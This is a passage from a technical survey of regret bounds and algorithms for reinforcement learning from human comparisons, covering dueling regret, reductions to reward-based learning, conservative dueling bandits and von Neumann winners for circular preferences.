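The random weights sometimes make the estimated reward too high for a kind of trajectory on which the learner has little data, and the new policy then produces trajectories of that kind. Methods that explore deliberately search for the pair of policies whose comparison would be most informative, a search that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues describe as computationally intractable even in tabular problems. With random weights, the learner only has to solve one ordinary reinforcement learning problem per round.

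Randomized Preference Optimization is another black-box reduction, but it runs the reward-based algorithm to completion in every round, whereas P2R runs it once and supplies its rewards along the way. The regret bound does not count the episodes in these runs, so the method suits problems with a simulator that takes little compute to run.

The table gives the factor that multiplies $\sqrt{T}$ in three regret bounds, for 10 features and different ranges of utility. It leaves out logarithms and factors that depend on the episode length, and the bounds apply to different kinds of problem, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

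| Method | Bound | Range 1 | Range 5 | Range 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | $d\sqrt{T}/\alpha$ | 51 | 1,500 | 220,000 |
| Wu and Sun | $d^3\sqrt{T/\alpha}$ | 2,300 | 12,000 | 150,000 |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T/\alpha}$ | 71 | 390 | 4,700 |

With a range of 5, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' bound guarantees an average regret of 0.1 after about $1.5 \times 10^7$ comparisons, while the bound for P2R with OMLE guarantees a 0.1-optimal policy after about $2.3 \times 10^9$. Most of the difference comes from the slope $\alpha$, which enters the first bound as $1/\alpha$ and the second as $1/\alpha^2$.

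The new method also compares each policy with the previous one instead of a fixed reference, which should keep the differences small once the policies are good. Its bound does not reflect this and still contains the worst slope in its main term. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues say that a more careful confidence set could avoid the slope, but that in earlier work the slope reappeared in the regret bound.

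### Asking less often

The basic version of Randomized Preference Optimization requests a comparison in every round, while the version with experimental design selects only the most informative pairs from each batch to compare. Wu and Sun's algorithm requests a comparison only when it is uncertain enough about which of two trajectories the person would prefer, and they claim a nearly optimal trade-off between regret and the number of comparisons.

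If the best action is always better than the others by some margin $\Delta$, the number of comparisons can stay bounded however many rounds the algorithm runs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* proves this for one-step problems with linear utilities. Its algorithm needs on the order of $d^2/\Delta^2$ comparisons, where $d$ is the number of features, and its total regret is of order $d^2/\Delta$. With 10 features and a margin of 0.1, that is 10,000 comparisons and a regret of 1,000, ignoring constants. An earlier algorithm had an extra factor of $A^3$ in its comparison bound, where $A$ is the number of actions, so with ten actions its bound would be $10^7$.

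The margin plays the same role here as the target accuracy in P2R. Once the learner has estimated every utility to within a fraction of $\Delta$, it can pick the best action without error and needs no more comparisons. The bounds don't include the slope of the link, but one of the algorithm's parameters grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$, so this method probably also needs many comparisons when the utilities span a wide range.

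### How low the count could go

For linear dueling bandits, the best possible regret is of order $d\sqrt{T}$, and GINOP achieves this up to logarithmic factors when $T$ is large. A learner therefore needs at least about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds before its average regret falls to $\varepsilon$. P2R's bound has the same dependence on $d$ and $\varepsilon$ in a one-step problem, where its tolerance is about $\varepsilon$. For such problems, only the bound's dependence on the slope could be improved much.

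The gap is wider for the tabular problem at the start of this section. The lower bound that Xu and colleagues quote, $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|/\varepsilon^2$, is only 5,000 comparisons. Their method would need about 500,000, although it relies on a different assumption about the person and compares partial trajectories instead of single steps. P2R's bound is more than a thousand times higher than that. These results don't show that a black-box method has to need so many comparisons, and the factor of 50 from the confidence set is certainly avoidable.

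Asking more people does not reduce the total number of answers either, though it can let the learner finish in fewer episodes. The lower bound of Shi and colleagues for $M$ sources and $K$ episodes includes a term of order $\sqrt{K/M}$. The average regret per episode, measured in probability of winning, can therefore fall below $\varepsilon$ only if the total number of answers $KM$ is at least about $1/\varepsilon^2$.

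### Counts in experiments

Practical systems have worked with far fewer answers than any of these bounds. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots from people's choices between clips of one or two seconds. With about 700 answers per task, the robots in most cases performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. For Atari games they used about 5,500 answers, and the results were more mixed.

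The bounds may be so much higher for several reasons. They cover the hardest problem of each kind, while simulated robots move smoothly and earn similar rewards for similar movements. Short clips also keep the differences in utility small, so the link function stays steep. Finally, the robots' policies were only shown to score about as well as policies trained on the true reward, not to be within some $\varepsilon$ of the best.

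More recent experiments support the same conclusion but give less information about the number of answers. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues found that choosing pairs by experimental design required significantly fewer comparisons than their basic method to reach about the same performance.

In Chen and colleagues' main test, a learned reward model took the place of the human judges. After three rounds of training, SE-POPO won 73.3 percent of comparisons on held-out prompts, against 73.0 percent for XPO, which also explores actively, and 72.4 percent for iterative DPO, which does not. On the public benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for the length of the responses, SE-POPO scored 40.1, XPO 38.2 and iterative DPO 36.1. These gains are small compared with the theoretical gap between a polynomial and an exponential number of comparisons. The main experiments show that updating the comparison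 model is practical, but they did not vary the range of rewards, so they do not show how the number of comparisons grows with that range.

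## Can both of the compared trajectories be kept good?

P2R compares every trajectory with the same reference, which a random policy produced before training began. If the reference is bad, one option in every comparison is bad, however good the learner's policy has become. This does no harm when the comparisons are only used to find a good policy, for example when paid annotators watch recordings of a robot. But a chatbot's users are affected by both of the answers they compare, so dueling regret is the measure that matters there.

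P2R's dueling regret does not have to grow linearly if a service runs P2R only until its policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal and then shows users two trajectories of that policy in each round. If the tolerance $g(\varepsilon)$ is proportional to $\varepsilon$, learning takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and comparisons, any of which may show users a bad trajectory. Each later round adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the regret. The total over $T$ rounds is of order $1/\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon T$, and setting $\varepsilon$ to about $T^{-1/3}$ minimizes it at order $T^{2/3}$. Algorithms designed for dueling regret achieve order $\sqrt{T}$, which for a million rounds, ignoring constants, is 1,000 instead of 10,000.

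### Treating a pair of policies as one policy

An obvious way to get low dueling regret from a reward-based algorithm is to build a doubled environment, in which a state is a pair of states and an action is a pair of actions, so that one joint policy controls two robots. The reward of a joint trajectory is $r^*(\tau_1) - r^*(\tau_2)$. The person's answer is then a good-or-bad rating of the joint trajectory, and any algorithm that learns from such ratings can run unchanged.

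Kausik and colleagues prove that this black-box reduction fails whenever the policies do not all have the same value. Let $\pi_{\min}$ be the worst policy and $\Delta = V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_{\min})$. The highest possible value in the doubled environment is $\Delta$, which the learner gets by pairing the best policy with the worst. Its cardinal regret there is

$$\bar R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[\big(V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_{1,t})\big) + \big(V(\pi_{2,t}) - V(\pi_{\min})\big)\Big].$$

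Neither bracket can be negative. The shortfall of the second policy, $V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_{2,t})$, equals $\Delta$ minus the second bracket, so the dueling regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_D(T) = \frac12 \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[\big(V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_{1,t})\big) + \Delta - \big(V(\pi_{2,t}) - V(\pi_{\min})\big)\Big] \ge \frac{T\Delta}{2} - \frac{\bar R(T)}{2}.$$

If $\bar R(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$, the dueling regret grows in proportion to $T$. A better reward-based algorithm only makes the failure more certain. (The printed proof loses the factor of one half in its last lines, which does not affect the conclusion.)

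This example uses three policies for the two-step robot: $\pi_A$ is the best policy (value 1.8), $\pi_B$ takes the long route quickly (1.5), and $\pi_C$ takes the same route slowly (1.0). Each table cell gives the average reward in the doubled environment, followed by the dueling regret per round.

| First policy | Second is $\pi_A$ | Second is $\pi_B$ | Second is $\pi_C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_A$ | 0; 0 | 0.3; 0.15 | 0.8; 0.4 |
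| $\pi_B$ | −0.3; 0.15 | 0; 0.3 | 0.5; 0.55 |
| $\pi_C$ | −0.8; 0.4 | −0.5; 0.55 | 0; 0.8 |

Suppose the algorithm tries each of the nine pairs 1,000 times, correctly identifies the one with the highest reward, and plays it from then on.

| Rounds | Regret in the doubled environment | Dueling regret |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 7,200 | 3,300 |
| 100,000 | 7,200 | 39,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 7,200 | 399,700 |

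After 9,000 rounds the algorithm has solved its own problem perfectly, but half of what users see is still the worst policy. Computing a different reward from the answer would not help, because the answer is a fair coin toss for all three pairs on the table's diagonal, even though their dueling regrets are 0, 0.3 and 0.8. Sparring avoids this problem by rewarding each side's algorithm separately.

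### Playing only policies that could be best

Kausik and colleagues' own reduction is white-box. It takes the confidence sets from an optimistic algorithm for cardinal regret, such as POR-UCRL, and chooses the policies differently. A model here means a set of transition probabilities together with a utility. Each round has four steps:

1. It finds all models that still fit the observed transitions and the person's answers.
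2. It keeps every policy that is the best policy in at least one of these models.
3. For every pair of kept policies, it computes how much the models disagree about the difference between the two values. It plays the pair with the largest disagreement.
4. It asks the person to compare the two resulting trajectories and adds the answer to the data.

Step 1 still uses the doubled environment to fit the utility to the answers, but the learner no longer tries to maximise that environment's reward.

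Suppose the answers so far put the advantage of $\pi_A$ over $\pi_B$ between −0.1 and 0.5, and its advantage over $\pi_C$ between 0.3 and 1.5. If every combination is possible, the advantage of $\pi_B$ over $\pi_C$ lies between −0.2 and 1.6, so this comparison is the most uncertain. But $\pi_C$ is worse than $\pi_A$ in every model, so step 2 removes it. The learner then plays $\pi_A$ against $\pi_B$, with a dueling regret of 0.15 per round instead of the 0.55 from playing $\pi_B$ against $\pi_C$. Once the data rule out that $\pi_B$ is better, only $\pi_A$ remains, and the learner plays it against itself, which incurs no regret and gives no information.

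The proof shows that the disagreement in step 3 limits the shortfall of both policies. For a model $M$, write $D_M(\pi, \pi') = V_M(\pi) - V_M(\pi')$, and let $w_t(\pi, \pi')$ be the largest difference between $D_M(\pi, \pi')$ and $D_{M'}(\pi, \pi')$ over all remaining models $M$ and $M'$. Each policy $\pi_{i,t}$ that the learner plays is the best policy in some remaining model $M_i$, so $D_{M_i}(\pi^*, \pi_{i,t}) \le 0$. If the true model $M^*$ also remains, then

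$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_{i,t}) \le D_{M^*}(\pi^*, \pi_{i,t}) - D_{M_i}(\pi^*, \pi_{i,t}) \le w_t(\pi^*, \pi_{i,t}) \le w_t(\pi_{1,t}, \pi_{2,t}).$$

The last inequality holds because $\pi^*$ is among the kept policies and the learner chose the pair with the largest $w_t$. A round can therefore have large regret only if its comparison is uncertain, and such comparisons shrink the confidence set.

Theorem 3 of Kausik and colleagues bounds the dueling regret by $\widetilde O(C_P + C_F)$. Here $C_P$ is the total error over $T$ rounds that comes from not knowing the transitions, and $C_F$ is the total error that comes from not knowing the differences in utility. With POR-UCRL's confidence sets and one comparison at the end of each episode, Corollary 1 gives

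$$\mathrm{Reg}_D(T) = \widetilde O\Big(\big(|\mathcal{S}|\sqrt{H|\mathcal{A}|} + \sqrt{d_E d_C}\big)\sqrt{T}\Big),$$

where $d_E$ is the eluder dimension of the class of utilities and $d_C$ the logarithm of its covering number. This is the same expression as for POR-UCRL's cardinal regret. It does not display the link's slope, although the theorem assumes that the inverse of the link is not too steep.

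Low dueling regret also yields a good policy. A policy drawn at random from those the learner ran has an average shortfall of $\mathrm{Reg}_D(T)/T$, so on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough to find an $\varepsilon$-optimal one. Unlike P2R, the method needs a person's answer in every round. It also searches over all pairs of policies and all pairs of models, and the policies may depend on the whole history of an episode. Kausik and colleagues give a second version for algorithms that add exploration bonuses instead of keeping confidence sets.

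### The linear version of 2021

Kausik and colleagues generalised this idea from Pacchiano and colleagues, who had used it in a single algorithm for utilities that are linear in $d$ trajectory features, with a logistic link. In that setting each policy has a vector $\phi(\pi)$ of average features. The algorithm fits the weights $\hat w$ to the answers by maximum likelihood and keeps a policy $\pi$ if, for every other policy $\pi'$,

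$$\big(\phi(\pi) - \phi(\pi')\big)^\top \hat w + \gamma_t \big\|\phi(\pi) - \phi(\pi')\big\|_{\bar V_t^{-1}} \ge 0.$$

The first term is the estimated advantage of $\pi$, and the second allows for uncertainty. The norm is large when the two policies' average features differ in a direction that earlier pairs covered poorly. The algorithm plays the pair of kept policies with the largest norm.

The matrix $\bar V_t$ records the average features of the policies played so far, but the person judges single trajectories, whose features can differ from those averages by chance. The accuracy of $\hat w$ therefore depends on another matrix, built from the trajectories the person saw. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that $\bar V_t$ is at most about twice this other matrix, plus a term that grows only logarithmically with $T$. This lets them judge policies by average features while learning from single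 trajectories.

If the transitions are known, the regret is of order $d\sqrt{T}/\alpha$, for features and weights of bounded size. Unknown transitions add two terms:

$$\widetilde O\left(\left(\frac{d}{\alpha} + H^2\sqrt{d|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|} + H^{3/2}|\mathcal{S}|\sqrt{d|\mathcal{A}|}\right)\sqrt{T}\right).$$

For linear utilities, Corollary 1 replaces the two added terms with $|\mathcal{S}|\sqrt{H|\mathcal{A}|}$. This is smaller than the second added term by a factor of $H\sqrt{d}$, which is about 32 for ten steps and ten features.

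### A gap in the general bound

Corollary 1 relies on a lemma that is false in general. A comparison gives the learner information about $r(\tau_1) - r(\tau_2)$, so the regret depends on the eluder dimension of the class of such differences. In Lemma 2, Kausik and colleagues claim that this dimension, at tolerance $\varepsilon$, is at most nine times the dimension of the original class at tolerance $\varepsilon/2$. The proof uses the inequality $a^2 + b^2 \le 2(a+b)^2$, which fails for $a = 1$ and $b = -1$. This case occurs when two candidate utilities differ by the same constant on both trajectories, a difference that the learner cannot detect from comparisons.

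A small class is a counterexample to the lemma itself, not just to its proof. It has $n$ options $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and $n$ candidates $f_1, \dots, f_n$, where $f_i$ gives $x_i$ the utility $i + 1$ and every other option the utility $i$.

The eluder dimension of this class is only 5. The neighbours $f_i$ and $f_{i-1}$ differ by 2 on $x_i$, by 0 on $x_{i-1}$ and by 1 everywhere else. After four options their squared differences can add up to as little as 3, so a difference of 2 on the fifth option is still a surprise because it exceeds $\sqrt{3}$. After five options the sum is at least 4, so a sixth option cannot be a surprise, because the neighbours never differ by more than $\sqrt{4} = 2$. For candidates that are further apart, surprises stop after fewer options.

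Taking differences removes the level $i$. The utility difference between $x_k$ and $x_n$ is then 1 under candidate $f_k$ and 0 under every other candidate except $f_n$. Each of the pairs $(x_1, x_n), (x_2, x_n), \dots, (x_{n-2}, x_n)$ is independent of its predecessors, because $f_k$ and $f_{n-1}$ agree on the first $k - 1$ pairs and disagree on the $k$-th. The dimension is therefore at least $n - 2$. For $n = 1{,}000$ it is at least 998, while the lemma would allow at most 45.

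A learner that sees utilities can nearly identify $i$ from any single option. But if it sees only comparisons, each answer is a fair coin toss unless one of the two options is $x_i$, so it has to search through all the options, as with the combination lock. The lemma still fails if the utilities are divided by $n$ to keep them in a fixed range, because Corollary 1 uses a tolerance that shrinks as $1/T$.

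Theorem 3 is unaffected because it does not use the lemma. In Corollary 1, $d_E$ must be redefined as the eluder dimension of the class of differences. For linear utilities this changes nothing, because the differences are linear in $\phi(\tau_1) - \phi(\tau_2)$ with the same $d$ weights. In the example, however, the factor $\sqrt{d_E}$ rises from about 2 to at least 32.

P2R's bound allows the free constant to multiply the dimension by a factor of order $H/\varepsilon_0$. In the same class, with utilities of up to $H = n + 1$ and a tolerance just below 1, the constant can again cancel the level $i$, which raises the dimension from 5 to about $H$. No bound for general classes can therefore avoid this growth.

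### Other ways to count the loss

Whether a bad second option matters depends on the application. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (Hilgendorf, 2018) describes two measures. Strong regret, which Yue and Joachims introduced in 2009, averages the shortfalls of both options, as dueling regret does. Weak regret, which Yue and colleagues added in 2012, counts only the shortfall of the better option. Hilgendorf considers strong regret suitable when a bad option spoils the outcome or two good ones improve it, as with search results. Weak regret fits better when users can ignore the worse option.

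By this measure the naive pair reduction succeeds. Its weak regret is at most $\bar R(T)$, and in the run above it stops growing at 1,700, because $\pi_A$ is one of the two policies in every later round. P2R's bad reference does no harm by this measure either. Hilgendorf cites a 2017 result by Chen and Frazier that weak regret can even stay bounded forever in bandits with a Condorcet winner. A learner that has found the winner can keep it on one side of each comparison and try anything on the other without adding weak regret. If an adversary chooses the outcomes, Hilgendorf's own bound for $K$ arms is of order $\sqrt{KT\log K}$.

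Ailon and colleagues proposed a regret that counts only the option the user picks, and it lies between the weak regret and the dueling regret. For $\pi_B$ against $\pi_C$ under a logistic link, the weak regret is 0.3, the regret of the chosen trip is about 0.49, and the dueling regret is 0.55.

Another choice is whether to measure losses in utility or in chances of winning. Pacchiano and colleagues define the preference regret of a round as the average of $\Pr[\pi^* \succ \pi_{i,t}] - \frac12$ over its two policies, with the link applied to the difference in value. For utilities in a narrow range they show that it is between 0.13 and 0.5 times the dueling regret. A similar conversion works for any range $R$. For positive differences the logistic curve bends downwards, so it lies above the straight line that joins its values at 0 and $R$, and below its tangent at 0, which has slope $\frac14$.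 Therefore

$$\frac{\sigma(R) - \frac12}{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}_D(T) \le \mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{pref}}(T) \le \frac14\,\mathrm{Reg}_D(T).$$

| Range $R$ | Dueling regret is at most this multiple of preference regret | The same from the slope bound, $1/\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 150 |
| 10 | 20 | 22,000 |

For the logistic link, the conversion thus adds a factor of only about $2R$. The exponential factors in many regret bounds come from estimating utilities where the logistic curve is flat, not from the conversion. These results do not apply to the actual win rates of random trajectories.

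### Later uses

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a handwritten reward function and learns a correction from comparisons. Its method is designed to compare the best policy for the corrected reward with a fixed reference policy. The version with a regret bound does so only if both policies could still be optimal and the uncertainty of their comparison is within a factor $C_1$ of the largest. Otherwise it compares the most uncertain pair. Its regret is at most $C_1$ times the bound of Pacchiano and colleagues, up to logarithmic factors.

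Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues drop this safeguard in their experiments because computing the set of possibly optimal policies is intractable in the four simulated tasks, which include traffic control and insulin dosing. They always use the reference policy instead, and acknowledge that the regret bounds do not apply. With simulated answers, the method matched or beat every alternative in final performance, even with a randomly initialised reference. It found good policies with few comparisons, but one trajectory in each comparison could remain bad throughout, as in P2R.

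The rule of playing the most uncertain pair may select two poor options early on, when almost any option could still be the best. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) addresses this for one-step problems in which a trusted baseline option is available in every round. An option's score is its probability of beating the best option, which is at most one half. After every round, the score of the better option in each pair, summed over the rounds so far, must be at least $1 - \rho$ times the baseline's total, where $\rho$ is the loss the operator accepts.

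For linear utilities, the learner proposes the most uncertain pair of possible winners and computes an upper bound $c$ on its dueling regret. The better option then has a score of at least $\frac12 - \frac{c}{4}$. If showing this pair could break the constraint, the learner instead shows the baseline with the possible winner whose comparison with the baseline is most uncertain. Showing the baseline twice would be just as safe, but the answer would be random and teach the learner nothing. By the triangle inequality, the replacement pair is at least half as uncertain as the proposed one, so the learner keeps learning.

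Suppose $\rho = 0.1$ and the baseline is 0.5 worse than the best option, so its score is 0.378. The learner may show a new pair immediately if $c$ is at most 0.64. If $c$ is 2, the score has no useful lower limit, and the learner must first show the baseline in nine rounds, each adding 0.038 to its budget.

Deb and colleagues prove that the constraint holds at all times with high probability, and that the regret is of order

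$$\frac{d\sqrt{T}}{\alpha} + \frac{\Delta_b\, d^2}{\alpha^2\rho^2 s^2},$$

where $\Delta_b$ is the baseline's largest possible shortfall and $s$ its lowest possible score. The second term does not grow with $T$, but it is large. With the numbers above, ten features and a utility range of 1, it is about 900,000, and the first term overtakes it only after some 300 million rounds. In simulations the learner satisfied the constraint in every round, while versions without it broke it early on in nearly all settings. Because the constraint looks only at the better option, it still allows a poor partner next to the baseline.

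## What replaces the reduction when no utility explains the comparisons?

A utility ranks all trajectories, so it cannot explain preferences that go in a circle. A person sometimes has circular preferences, and a group can have them even if each of its members is consistent. Suppose a robot tidies an office kitchen and can leave it in one of three arrangements, A, B or C. From best to worst, 30 percent of the staff rank them A, B, C, 40 percent rank them B, C, A, and 30 percent rank them C, A, B. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen employee prefers the arrangement in the row to the one in the column.

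| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, so no utility can explain the table.

P2R may not detect that no utility explains the comparisons. If its candidate functions can assign any utility to each arrangement, it finds one that fits its comparisons with the reference. Under a logistic link with A as the reference, it labels A, B and C as 0, −0.41 and 0.85, and the robot learns to produce C. With B as the reference the robot learns to produce A, and with C as the reference it learns to produce B. The reference comes from one random episode, so that episode's outcome determines what the robot learns. Whichever arrangement it learns to produce, another beats it 60 or 70 percent of the time.

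### The von Neumann winner

No single arrangement is a sensible goal here, but a random choice among them can be. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, proposed this goal for learning from comparisons and named it the von Neumann winner. Write $M[\tau,\tau']$ for the probability that the person prefers $\tau$ to $\tau'$, and $U(\pi,\pi')$ for its average when $\pi$ produces $\tau$ and $\pi'$ produces $\tau'$. A possibly randomised policy $\pi^*$ is a von Neumann winner if

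$$U(\pi^*, \pi) \ge \tfrac12 \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

In the kitchen, let the robot choose A, B and C with probabilities $w_A$, $w_B$ and $w_C$. Its advantage over an opponent is its probability of winning minus one half:

- against A, $-0.1\,w_B + 0.2\,w_C$
- against B, $0.1\,w_A - 0.2\,w_C$
- against C, $-0.2\,w_A + 0.2\,w_B$

All three are zero when the probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. This mixture wins half of its comparisons against each arrangement, and so against any mixture of them. In any cycle of three options, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C has the smallest probability because A and B are the most evenly matched pair.

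A von Neumann winner always exists if there are finitely many options. The comparisons define a game in which two players each choose a mixture, draw an option from it, and score a point if their option wins. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the highest expected score the first player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the second player can limit the first. The players are in identical positions, so this score is one half, and a mixture that guarantees it is a von Neumann winner. If some option beats every other more than half the time (a Condorcet winner), it is the only von Neumann winner.

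Other ways to choose a winner are less stable than the von Neumann winner. The Borda winner is the option with the best chance of beating a uniformly random opponent. In the kitchen example, that is B, with 53 percent. Adding an identical copy of A to the list makes C the Borda winner, with 55 percent, but changes the von Neumann winner only by dividing A's weight of 0.4 between the two copies. Dudík and colleagues consider this stability important because a large class of policies may contain many duplicates.

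For an approximate winner, Wang and colleagues measure the error by the duality gap:

$$\mathrm{DGap}(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \max_{\pi} U(\pi,\pi_2) - \min_{\pi} U(\pi_1,\pi).$$

A policy $\pi$ is an $\varepsilon$-approximate von Neumann winner if the gap of the pair $(\pi,\pi)$ is at most $\varepsilon$, which means no opponent beats $\pi$ with probability above $\frac12 + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$. A robot that always produces C has a gap of 0.4, because B beats it 70 percent of the time. Choosing uniformly among the three reduces the gap to 0.07.

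### A game between two copies of the environment

In a multi-step problem, the options are policies, and there are too many to list in a table. Wang and colleagues therefore turn the search for a winner into a game between two players, each controlling its own copy of the environment. When both episodes end, the first player receives $M[\tau,\tau']$, which it tries to maximise and the second player tries to minimise. Wang and colleagues show that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its policy alone, each player's policy is a von Neumann winner of the original problem.

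The doubled environment of Kausik and colleagues also contains two copies, but one joint policy controls both robots and does best by making the second perform as badly as possible. In the game, a separate player controls the second robot and tries to make it win.

Each player may see only its own copy. If the second player could watch the first robot choose arrangement B, it could respond with A and win 60 percent of the time. That policy would be useless for a robot working alone, with no opponent to watch.

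### Comparing final states

The game becomes easier when people judge only the final states, for example how the kitchen looks at the end. Each player can then use an algorithm for adversarial Markov decision processes, in which the transitions stay the same but an opponent may change the rewards in every episode. In each of $K$ episodes, the two algorithms do the following:

1. Each one picks a policy and runs it in its own copy.
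2. The person compares the two final states.
3. The algorithm whose state wins receives a reward of 1 for its last action, and the other receives 0. All earlier actions earn 0.

This is the multi-step version of Sparring, and like Saha and Gaillard's version for bandits, it needs no utility. Each algorithm's rewards change because its opponent keeps learning. But within one episode, the expected reward for the last action depends only on that action and the state where the robot takes it. If whole trajectories were compared, the expected reward would also depend on the earlier steps, and algorithms that look for Markov policies could fail.

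Theorem 12 of Wang and colleagues assumes that each algorithm's total regret against the best fixed policy is at most $\beta K^{1-c}$ for some $c$ between 0 and 1. Let $\bar\pi_1$ and $\bar\pi_2$ be the uniform mixtures of the policies that the two algorithms played, and let $\bar U$ be the first algorithm's average probability of winning. The two regret bounds give

$$\bar U \ge \max_\pi U(\pi,\bar\pi_2) - \frac{\beta}{K^c}, \qquad 1-\bar U \ge 1 - \min_\pi U(\bar\pi_1,\pi) - \frac{\beta}{K^c}.$$

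Adding them cancels $\bar U$ and shows that $\mathrm{DGap}(\bar\pi_1,\bar\pi_2) \le 2\beta/K^c$. The goal is a single policy that does well against every opponent, so we need to bound the gap of $\bar\pi_1$ paired with itself. Since $\bar\pi_2$ ties with itself, the first maximum is at least one half. Therefore $\bar\pi_1$ scores at least $\frac12 - 2\beta/K^c$ against every opponent, and its gap when paired with itself is at most $4\beta/K^c$. Running $K = (4\beta/\varepsilon)^{1/c}$ episodes is enough to find an $\varepsilon$-approximate winner.

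For tabular problems, an algorithm from 2019 has regret of order $\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|H^3K}$, which gives

$$K \approx \frac{|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is $5\times10^7$ rounds, each with one comparison. For a problem of the same size, P2R's bound was $5\times10^6$ episodes and $6.5\times10^8$ comparisons. The game needs fewer comparisons by these bounds because it never has to convert a win rate into a utility, but its $\varepsilon$ is an error in the probability of winning and guarantees nothing about utility.

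For problems with linear transitions and $d$ features, Wang and colleagues use an algorithm whose regret is of order $dH^2K^{6/7}$. Reaching a target accuracy of $\varepsilon$ then takes on the order of $d^7H^{14}/\varepsilon^7$ episodes, or $10^{28}$ for ten features, ten steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The exponents are large because the algorithm's regret rate is slow, not because of the reduction. Replacing the algorithm with one whose regret is of order $\sqrt K$ would need no new proof and would reduce the dependence on $\varepsilon$ to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

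The output is a mixture, so the robot must draw one of the $K$ stored policies before each episode. In tabular problems it can instead run the mixture for many episodes, count how often it takes each action in each state, and use these frequencies as a Markov policy. Wang and colleagues state that $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough, but their proof requires an error of at most $\varepsilon/(2H)$ at each step, which takes $H^2$ times as many episodes.

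### Comparing whole trajectories

When the preference depends on the whole trajectory, Wang and colleagues use another version of OMLE. It keeps the set of all transition models and the set of all preference functions $M$ that fit the data well. In each round it finds the policy that does best against its strongest opponent under the most favourable remaining transition model and preference function. It then finds the opponent that does best against this policy under the least favourable ones. It runs both policies, requests one comparison and updates the two sets.

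Theorem 13 bounds the duality gap of the mixture of the first policies after $T$ rounds by

$$\frac{4\xi}{T} + c\sqrt{\frac{d_M \ln(|\mathcal{M}|T/\delta)}{T}},$$

where $\xi$ is the total error from not knowing the transitions, $d_M$ is the eluder dimension of the class $\mathcal{M}$ of preference functions, and $c$ is a constant. In many problems $\xi$ grows as $\sqrt T$, so the number of rounds grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. The method also covers environments in which the learner observes the state only partly, under the same conditions as OMLE.

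The bound does not contain the link's slope explicitly, but $d_M$ can depend on it. *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) bounds the eluder dimension of preferences that apply an increasing link to a linear function of $d$ features. This eluder dimension is at most of order $d\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the link's largest slope divided by its smallest. For a logistic link and differences of up to 10, $\rho^2$ is about $3\times10^7$.

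Chen and colleagues had already studied general preferences with a white-box algorithm, PbOP. It fits the transitions and the preference function by least squares, then chooses its pair of policies using Pacchiano and colleagues' rule. Without rewards, there is no value function to predict when estimating the transitions, so PbOP tests its transition models on the function of the next state for which their predictions differ most.

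With linear preferences in $d_T$ features and transitions that are a mixture of $d_P$ known models, the regret over $K$ episodes is of order

$$d_P\sqrt{HK} + d_T\sqrt{K}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $(d_P+d_T)\sqrt K$, so only a factor of $\sqrt H$ in the first term remains open. They describe the algorithm as computationally inefficient.

These bounds measure regret as the von Neumann winner's advantage over the two policies played, so a poor policy can have low regret. In the kitchen example, the winner ties with every arrangement, so a robot that always produced C would have no regret, although B beats C 70 percent of the time. Dudík and colleagues measure regret against the single policy that would have done best against all the learner's choices. By that measure, the regret of always producing C grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

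### Self-play with one player

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) showed that the second player is unnecessary. Its method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), compares trajectories from the same policy. The reward of a trajectory is its probability of being preferred to a random trajectory from the current policy $\pi_t$.

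Swamy and colleagues prove this by starting two identical learners from the same policy. The game is symmetric, so both receive the same feedback and stay identical, and one of them is redundant. The result also follows directly from the definition of regret. In every round the current policy ties with itself and earns exactly one half, so a learner with total regret $\mathrm{Reg}(T)$ satisfies

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[U(\pi,\pi_t)-\tfrac12\Big] \le \mathrm{Reg}(T) \quad\text{for every policy } \pi.$$

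Dividing by $T$ shows that no policy beats the mixture of $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$ with probability above $\frac12 + \mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$. The duality gap is therefore at most $2\,\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$.

Wang and colleagues had left open whether a standard single-player problem could replace the game. SPO has a single player, but its rewards change whenever the policy does, so the problem is not standard. In the kitchen example, a robot that chooses uniformly finds that B wins most often and moves towards it. Once it mostly produces B, A wins more often, and after that C does. An algorithm designed for fixed rewards has no guarantee here. SPO's proof, like Theorem 12, requires an algorithm with low regret under changing rewards.

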